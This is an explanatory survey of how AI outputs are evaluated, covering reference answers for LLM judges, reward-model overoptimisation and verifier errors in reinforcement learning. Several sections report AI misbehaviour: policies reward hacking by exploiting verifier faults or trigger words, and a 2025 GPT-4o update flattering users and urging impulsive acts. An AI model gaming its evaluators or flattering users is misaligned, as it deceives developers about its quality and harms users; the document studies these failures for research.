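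The two fields were once closer. Before RLHF, researchers trained translation and summarisation models with overlap measures such as BLEU as the reward. The models learned to produce the right words in clumsy sentences. Measures that compare meaning reduced this problem, and researchers tested BLEURT first as a metric and later as a reward. According to Gehrmann, the InstructGPT paper on RLHF cites none of this earlier work on reinforcement learning for text and doesn't evaluate its reward model. (It does report how often the model predicted labelers' choices, so his second criticism goes too far.)

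Gehrmann ran two small experiments to find out what each field might be missing. In the first, evaluators saw pairs of translations from a multilingual version of RewardBench and had to pick the one that people had rated higher. Gehrmann used only pairs with similar ratings, which are harder to judge. He compared two large language models with CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters. Unlike the related metric COMET, CometKiwi needs no reference, so by its signature it is a reward model. The translation it scored higher counted as its choice.

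| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |

CometKiwi was the best evaluator of Chinese translations and nearly the best for German, though it was far smaller and older than its two rivals. But it did worse than both on translations into English. So a specialised metric can be excellent and cheap to run for some languages, but a developer would have to test it on each one. The experiment compared CometKiwi only with general language models, so it doesn't show how a reward model trained on human comparisons would have done.

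The second experiment tested whether evaluators can tell if the original article supports a summary's claims. Gehrmann gave several language models the instructions that human annotators had received and asked for a yes or no on 7,793 summaries. The best model's answers correlated with people's judgments at 0.50. A dedicated model reached 0.59, but it had trained on judgments from the same dataset, which a developer with a new task may not have. The two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human annotators agreed only 73% of the time. LLM judges may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

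Gehrmann wants researchers to share methods and to test new evaluators on both fields' benchmarks, but he opposes merging the fields, partly because their purposes differ. A metric usually measures one quality, such as whether an article supports its summary, under a standard definition. A reward model has to grade many kinds of response and often reflects one company's policies, for example on which requests its assistant should refuse. Such a model could be right for that company and still do badly on a public test.

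His other reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a developer trains a policy with a reward model that prefers friendly answers with the wrong count of primes. If the developer then measures the policy with the same reward model, the extra wrong answers will look like an improvement.

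## When does a reference answer help a judge, and when does it mislead?

A reference answer helps a judge most when the question has one correct answer, the reference gives that answer, and the judge couldn't have worked it out alone. It can mislead the judge when it is wrong or when it leaves out other correct answers or good responses. Researchers have studied these cases by giving the same judge the same responses with and without a reference.

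### Questions with one correct answer

VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues' test set, measures how often an evaluator correctly decides whether a response is right. The team took questions with reference answers from 41 sources, covering maths, logic and general reasoning, and had 22 language models answer 8,000 of them. At least two people labelled each retained response, and a more experienced annotator settled disagreements. The finished set has 250 questions for each of four answer types, from numbers to free text. Each question has one correct and one incorrect response, making 2,000 cases, so random guessing scores about 50%.

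The team ran LLM judges on these cases twice, once with the reference in the prompt and once without it.

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Qwen3-8B with a reference did much better than Qwen3-235B without one, although the larger model has about 30 times as many parameters. The smallest Llama model scored below chance with or without a reference, probably because it often failed to return a usable verdict.

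Even with a reference, judges made mistakes when correct answers looked different from it. They marked responses wrong for listing the right values in another order or for giving an equivalent but unsimplified formula. GPT-4o's judgments were right 93.2% of the time overall, but only 78.1% when the answer was an equation.

Yan and colleagues also tested six reward models. Since reward model scores have no fixed pass mark, the team counted how often each model scored the correct response higher than the incorrect one. The four general reward models did so for 62.4% to 69.6% of questions, and the two specialised ones for 75.9% and 78.0%. The model with the best score on RewardBench (93.3%) scored the correct response higher only 63.5% of the time in this test.

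These percentages aren't directly comparable with the judges' scores, because choosing the better of two responses is usually easier than deciding whether one response is correct. For example, if an evaluator's scores for correct and incorrect responses follow two bell curves of equal width, and it can classify single responses with 79% accuracy, it can pick the correct one from a pair 87% of the time. The reward models' results are therefore weaker than they look next to Qwen3-32B's 78.9% without a reference.

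### Harder cases and training runs

To build a second set, VerifyBench-Hard, the team had five strong LLM judges grade about 1.45 million responses from eighteen open models, then sampled from the cases where the judges split three to two. After human labelling, 1,000 cases remained. The response was incorrect in 709 of them, so an evaluator that rejects everything would score 70.9%.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and the largest CompassVerifier tied for the best score, 87.9%. (The paper's text gives 72.4% as the best score, but its table of results lists several higher scores.) GPT-4o scored 72.6%, barely more than a judge would score by rejecting every response. Math-Verify scored 76.0%, up from 67.0% on the ordinary set, because a strict checker benefits when most responses are wrong. The five judges that selected the cases scored between 48.5% and 71.8%, but the selection put them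 at a disadvantage, because at most three of them can be right about a case on which they split three to two. Their average therefore can't be much above 60%.

The team tested whether a more accurate verifier produces a better model by training Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with GRPO, using a different verifier in each run. The verifiers with the highest VerifyBench scores, gpt-oss-20b (94.8%) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%), led to clear gains on three maths tests. The less accurate verifiers were Qwen3-1.7B, Math-Verify and Llama 3.2 3B, and the paper reports that weak verifiers can make the trained model worse. It presents these results as curves without final figures, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

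In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on another model's solutions, keeping only those that a verifier accepted. Llama did better when gpt-oss-20b did the filtering than when a less accurate judge did. Both experiments support using accurate verifiers, but VerifyBench doesn't test whether a policy could learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes, a limitation that Yan and colleagues acknowledge.

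### When the judge couldn't have answered the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, including one on how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected the reference answers for these. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. The team left out the 14% of responses on which the graders didn't reach a clear verdict.

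Five of the six models then acted as judges. The team measured their agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases in which judge and graders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance. GPT-4o had these results when it graded one response at a time:

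| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human-written answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged little better than chance on questions it had got wrong. Using its own answer as the reference didn't help, since that answer was probably wrong too. A human-written reference made a large difference, raising kappa to 0.81. Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, so this score doesn't mean that GPT-4o judged better on questions it couldn't answer than on those it could. With a human reference, its F1, another measure of accuracy, was almost the same for both groups of questions (0.84 and 0.86).

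The other four judges also did much better with a reference on questions they had got wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, went from 0.13 without a reference to 0.69 with a human-written one. A good reference could also make up for a weaker judge. Over all questions, Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without references.

A further test compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. These figures pool the verdicts of all five judges:

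| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A developer may therefore save work by having people check a model's answers instead of writing references from scratch. An unrelated reference did no clear harm, perhaps because judges could detect it was irrelevant. But a plausible wrong reference was much worse than none, because it led judges to mark correct responses as wrong.

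Judges didn't always follow a wrong reference, even though the prompt told them the reference was always correct. In one case, the reference mixed up annuities and individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o pointed out the error and passed the correct response. Krumdick and colleagues observed this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

The study's design may exaggerate the benefit of human references. The human graders saw the same references and were told to treat them as correct. If a reference was wrong, a judge using it could match the graders' wrong verdict, while a judge without it might be right and still count as mistaken. Experts had checked the references, so this probably explains only a small part of the difference.

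The team also tested simpler evaluators on pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. Three word-overlap measures, which chose the response closer to the reference, had kappas between 0.15 and 0.28. Embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, reached 0.18 to 0.35. Five reward models, which weren't given the reference, reached 0.24 to 0.44. Even the weakest LLM judge with a human reference did better than all of these.

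With two options, a kappa of 0.24 to 0.44 corresponds to picking the correct response about 62% to 72% of the time. General reward models scored in nearly the same range on VerifyBench, so their poor results are less likely to come from a quirk of either test.

### Errors in answer keys and tests

Wrong references also occur in widely used tests. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's references for maths and reasoning, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and concluded that the area is 0. The correct area is 3, so a judge that relies on this reference would mark every correct response wrong.

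Expert-written references can also contain mistakes. One of the finance references gives 183.16 million divided by 550.75 million as 33.24%, but the correct result is 33.26%. The reference allows rounding to a whole percentage, which removes the difference, but a verifier that compares two decimal places would reject the correct answer.

Difficult tests are especially hard to check because few people can solve the problems. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard maths problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems across the whole collection, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI's page on the hardest group of problems.

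Tests for code can have the same fault as a wrong reference. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests for its task. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, which is at least 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, so a model might pass a faulty test by remembering the expected solution.

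OpenAI had good reason to start with the tasks that models failed, because wrong references cause a larger share of those failures as models improve. Suppose 5% of a test's references are wrong and no response matches them. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, about 10% of its recorded failures are really correct answers. A model that answers 98% correctly would have a recorded score of 93%, and 71% of its recorded failures would be correct answers.

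### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A reference can be correct but incomplete. If the question is "What do honeybees make?" and the only reference is "honey", a judge may fail the response "wax", which is also right.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied this problem with EVOUNA, a collection of answers to short factual questions. Its labels record whether each answer agrees with a list of references. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the references. From these checks, the team estimates that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, while about 4% of those it marks correct are wrong. A match is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

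LLM judges that see only the references also underrate correct answers. Judges scored 26 earlier answers that were labeled incorrect in EVOUNA but that annotators judged correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.29 to 0.34 from judges with only the references and 0.65 to 0.78 from judges with retrieved facts.

Feng and colleagues designed a grader, FactForm, that uses both kinds of information:

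1. A language model searches Wikipedia and writes a short factual note. It sees only the question, so the answer can't influence which facts it finds.
2. If the answer matches a reference, it gets 1 and the note plays no part.
3. If it doesn't match, the note decides. A different answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
4. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge relies on its own knowledge. A different answer then gets 0.75 if the judge thinks it correct, 0.5 if the judge is unsure and 0 otherwise.

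FactForm lowers the score if the answer also contains a false statement about what the question asked. The judge's direct estimate that the answer is correct makes up a tenth of the final score.

The team fixed its rules in advance, then compared FactForm with eight other graders on new answers. The table gives the average score for wrong answers, the average shortfall from 1 for correct answers, and the mean of these two errors.

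| Grader | Score for wrong answers | Shortfall for correct answers | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Reference occurs in the answer | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| LLM judge with references, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm gave wrong answers more credit than the yes-or-no judge did, but it rejected far fewer correct ones. Its advantage came entirely from answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the yes-or-no judge had the lower mean error (0.192 against 0.244). When references are complete and up to date, the extra search may therefore not be worth its cost, about four times that of an LLM judge with references. FactForm's lead also depended on using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, its mean error was no lower than the other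 graders'.

A grader whose errors all go in one direction can also lead a developer to the wrong decision. Some systems estimate their confidence in an answer and withhold it if the confidence is too low. To choose between two ways of estimating confidence, a and b, a developer can compare their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Feng and colleagues show that grading errors change the difference between the two Brier scores (a's minus b's) by

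−2 × the average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)(sᵢ − Yᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two confidences for answer i, sᵢ is the grader's score and Yᵢ is the true label. One correct answer in the study had a confidence of 0.72 under one method and 1.00 under the other. With the true label, the squared differences are 0.08 and 0, so the second method looks better. Exact match marked the answer wrong, which changes them to 0.52 and 1.00 and makes the first method look better. Every correct answer that a grader fails favours the less confident method in this way.

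In a pilot with 141 answers, exact match rejected 42% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. The confidence methods chosen using exact-match labels looked better than the model's own stated confidence, but they were worse when scored against human labels. At a threshold of 0.8, they withheld about 57 more correct answers per 100 than stated confidence did, and only 8 more wrong ones. When the team repeated the study on new questions, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

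### When the reference is one good answer among many

No list of references could include every good response to a task such as summarising. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 310 news summaries from FRANK, a dataset in which people labelled whether the original article supports each sentence. The judge checked the same summaries for errors, each time with different material beside them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors it flagged and the share of correct sentences it left alone, so 0.5 is chance.

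| Material beside the summary | Errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| A reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only a reference summary did not help. Giving it both the article and a reference summary removed most of the article's benefit, because the judge then flagged many more correct sentences. Suppose a storm closed two schools and a bridge, and the reference mentions only the schools. A summary that mentions the bridge is accurate, but a judge that relies on the reference will mark the claim about the bridge as unsupported. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, though they didn't test this.

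The reference answer helped the judge on HaluEval QA, where each question has one correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and response, 0.852 with a background text added, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead of that text. Part of this gain arose because the correct responses repeated the reference, which made them easy to recognise. The judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the background text (85%).

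Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference answer helps a judge when no other answer is acceptable, and misleads the judge when many others are. The evidence comes from one judge and one dataset for each kind of task, and the question-answering test wasn't part of the original plan. The results were stable across three runs of each test.

That conclusion probably doesn't hold for all open-ended tasks. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment on health conversations, training with a judge that had reference answers produced a better model than training with a judge that had neither references nor rubrics. Those references showed what a good answer should contain. The FRANK judge had to decide whether an article supports a sentence, and a short reference summary leaves out most of the facts needed for that. For an open-ended task, a reference may be a useful example of a good answer without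 being a reliable list of everything that is true.

A judge may also use its own guess as a reference. On HaluEval QA, Gemini flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject responses that differed from it. The two prompts also differed in wording, which could account for part of the change. Their explanation would also fit Krumdick and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o judged poorly on questions it had itself answered incorrectly.

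When a response is based on a document, giving the judge that document is safer than giving it a reference, and using a more capable judge doesn't make up for leaving the document out. Kumar and colleagues had three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, check 1,100 claims. The worst judge with the source documents reached a balanced accuracy of 0.775, compared with 0.587 for the best judge without them. The judge also needs the right document. On answers written from retrieved passages, giving the judge passages that belonged to another question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

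The judge may not need the whole source. In another test on such answers, one judge saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% for a judge that saw the full source, but raised slightly more false alarms (3.73 per error-free answer, compared with 3.36). When the judge saw the full source with numbered sentences and had to cite one for each error, false alarms fell to 2.88 and it still found almost as many errors.

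## What happens when a language model is trained to please each evaluator?

Training a policy on an evaluator's score usually improves its responses at first, but the policy also learns tricks that raise the score without improving the response. With a reward model, quality tends to rise and then fall while the score keeps climbing. A verifier's mistakes may ruin the policy if it can learn to trigger them; otherwise, they may only slow training. Researchers have studied pairwise judges much less as a source of reward.

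### How a reward model's score separates from quality

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring it with people would be expensive, because researchers need the true quality of responses at many points in training. The team instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

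They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so no training is needed to compute it. These formulas fitted the true score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores 0. The constant α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d = 1.67, which corresponds to n of about 43.

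| n | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The proxy's score rises with each row of this table, so a developer who looked only at that score would pick n = 60,000 and get worse responses than with n = 4.

With the same constants, the reinforcement learning curve peaks much later, at d = 10.3. The later peak doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because the real constants differ between the methods and reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement. The methods looked similar when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A limit on divergence that works for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to when to stop reinforcement learning.

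The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy but peaked at almost the same distance.

Random noise in the proxy's scores can't fully explain these curves. If a score is the true quality plus ordinary noise, picking the highest-scoring response partly selects for favorable noise, so quality still rises, but by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

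### What later work adds to the curve

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices to measure quality. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but didn't stop quality from declining.

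Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and found the n that gave each proxy its highest true score.

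The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation between proxies. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fit almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55. If the formula held beyond the range of the data, another gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

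Their theory also implies that developers should let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller divergence gives up some improvement, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. But Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning. They didn't train a policy, and their "true" score came from a model.

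### GPT-4o in April 2025

A gold model can't show what happens when people's feedback differs from what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT at the time, shows how serious such a difference can be.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version went too far in pleasing users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour wasn't acceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

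OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably contributed, since users sometimes reward agreement, but OpenAI's account doesn't isolate its effect. The company's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

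OpenAI's tests before launch covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so they partly measured the same approval the model had been trained to get. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good user results, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over bad behaviour even when the numbers look good.

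Collecting more clicks wouldn't have solved this problem. A model trained on more clicks would have predicted users' approval more accurately, but OpenAI wanted something other than approval.

### When a verifier's mistakes only slow training

A verifier with correct reference answers measures something closer to what the developer wants. It still makes mistakes, and their effect can be worked out with a short formula. Let p be the probability that the policy's response is right. Let TPR (true positive rate) be the share of right answers that pass, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of wrong answers that pass. The mean reward is

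TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·p

Suppose TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.1. If the policy improves from 50% to 60% correct, its mean reward rises from 0.50 to 0.58, compared with a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 under a perfect verifier. GRPO compares each response with its group's average, so the constant FPR cancels out and the useful signal is 80% as strong. If TPR equals FPR, there is no signal, and if TPR is lower than FPR, training favours wrong answers. (GRPO in its usual form also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the factor somewhat.)

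This calculation assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that policies often learn despite a lot of this random error. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, the verifier gave the opposite reward on 40% of questions, which leaves a fifth of the signal. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. When rewards were reversed on half the questions, the model didn't learn, as the formula predicts.

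Other results fit the formula less well. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although 40% of the signal remained. The formula also treats wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an answer as equally harmful, but wrongly accepting seems to do more harm. In a coding experiment by Rad and colleagues with TPR − FPR held at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when the verifier mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. It scored 20.8 with an accurate verifier.

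### When a mistake becomes a target

Some verifier errors depend on the form of the response. If a verifier passes every response that contains a certain word, the policy can earn full marks by writing that word. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by building such errors into a verifier for arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy's accuracy was 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 0.6% when the verifier accepted one trigger word, and 64.3% when it accepted another. The policy didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

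The damage depended on how often the policy wrote the trigger before training and on how much extra reward the trigger brought. A verifier can therefore look accurate before training and still fail badly. If only 1% of the starting model's wrong answers contain the trigger, the false positive rate is 1%, but once training has made the trigger common, almost every wrong answer passes.

Models don't always learn to exploit the errors in real verifiers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on programming tasks whose published tests let some wrong programs through. The gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other tasks hardly changed, and wrong programs didn't pass more often over 800 training steps.

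A verifier that wrongly rejects answers can also steer a policy. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. The policy still solved the problem correctly, so this did little harm beyond the change of language. Wrong reference answers do more harm. When Zhu and Kang used a model's own wrong answers as references, average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong references and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

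### Rule-based and model-based verifiers in training

Rule-based verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which is less dangerous than accepting wrong ones. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier that uses a language model to recheck answers the rules reject. To test its effect on training, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with different verifiers and averaged its scores on six tests. The table shows the best result from each run.

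| Verifier used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 |
| Rules plus a small general model | 57.3 |
| Rules plus the same model, trained to verify | 55.6 |

Adding the general model raised the score by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. Training that model to verify made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but a worse source of reward. It accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and fewer of the answers it accepted were wrong.

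The team checked its training rewards against GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 training steps, the trained verifier's rewards rose sharply, but GPT-4o's verdicts did not improve. The policy had learned to produce outputs that the verifier accepted even though they contained no real answer, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed. This is called reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting the evaluator's faults instead of doing the task better. Accurate verifiers led to better policies in VerifyBench's training runs, but a verifier that is accurate on ordinary answers can evidently still be exploited.

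How a model-based verifier gives its verdict may matter more. The verifier that failed writes out its reasoning before deciding. A 3-billion-parameter xVerify model, which gives its verdict directly, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average reward throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading response more opportunities to influence the verdict. But the general model in the successful hybrid also writes out its reasoning. It often accepted empty or misleading answers in separate tests, so the policy may not have been strong enough to find this weakness.

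A model-based verifier is most useful when answers are hard to compare by rule. On general science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid's lead over rules alone grew to 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the training answers are hard to check. When answers are easier to check, a more accurate verifier may improve the trained model only slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, although much more accurate than Math-Verify, improved a trained policy by only 0.8 points.

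A verifier's error rates can also change as the policy improves. Zhou and colleagues tested a verifier without reference answers on responses from increasingly strong models, and the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%. This wasn't a training experiment, and a reference answer may prevent much of the decline. Still, the result is a reason to measure errors on the policy's own responses before and during training.

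Most of the evidence on verifiers comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy. These models can improve even when the reward carries no information. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the test problems may have been in Qwen's earlier training data. A rise in a Qwen model's score on an old maths test is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works.

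### Pairwise judges as a source of reward

Reinforcement learning normally needs a number for each response, but a pairwise judge only chooses between two. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, turned choices into rewards as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and a program divides them into random pairs.
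2. An LLM judge compares each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time.
3. If the judge picks the same response both times, the winner gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one. If not, the pair counts as a tie and the policy learns nothing from it.
4. Longer winners get smaller rewards. If the winning responses have 100 and 200 words, they get 1 and 0.5, while each loser gets −1.
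5. Each response can also earn a diversity reward for differing in meaning from others in its group.

The combined rewards then go into a GRPO-style update. The team trained three small Qwen models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, to play characters in conversation. They compared their method with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, both of which used a separate score for each response. The 3-billion-parameter model had these results:

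| Training | Character's style | Character's knowledge | General answer quality | Groups of distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 4.20 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| PPO with scores | 4.71 | 4.72 | 2.74 | 1.54 |
| GRPO with scores | 4.88 | 4.79 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| Pairwise, no diversity reward | 4.97 | 4.90 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Pairwise with diversity reward | 4.99 | 4.93 | 2.60 | 2.27 |

The closest comparison is between GRPO and the pairwise method without the diversity reward. The pairwise method produced slightly better role-playing and better general answers than GRPO, but no more variety. The diversity reward gave the full method its extra variety but also lowered the quality of its general answers. The pairwise method also corrected for length and left out ties, so comparing responses directly may not explain all of its advantage.

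Every method made this model's general answers worse than before training. With the smallest model, the full pairwise method scored well below GRPO on general answer quality (2.25 against 2.99). Cao and colleagues leave larger models and human raters to future work, so their results support pairwise rewards for small role-playing models but not yet for chat assistants in general.

A pairwise reward also can't show that every response is bad. If all the responses to a maths problem are wrong, a pairwise judge still picks winners, and training makes those wrong answers more likely.

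Swapping the order of responses removes only errors that depend on order. A judge swayed by an assertive tone, like those in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments, could prefer the assertive response in both orders. The model being trained could then learn to sound assertive instead of improving its content. Cao and colleagues corrected for length but not for other features of style.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

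In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising divergence from the starting model during RLHF worked much like stopping training early. The penalty made the true score level off sooner but didn't raise it at any given divergence, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. A penalty can therefore limit overoptimisation without improving the reward model. If a verifier makes random errors, the penalty can even lower final accuracy, because the errors weaken the reward but not the penalty.

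**Ensembles.** A developer can train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, so that a response must score well on more than one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The method works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Reward models trained on the same thumbs-up clicks would probably all give higher scores to responses that agree with the user. Gupta and Joshi also cite an estimate that nine leading LLM judges provide only about as much independent information as two. The methods they review for combining such judges haven't been tested in reinforcement learning.

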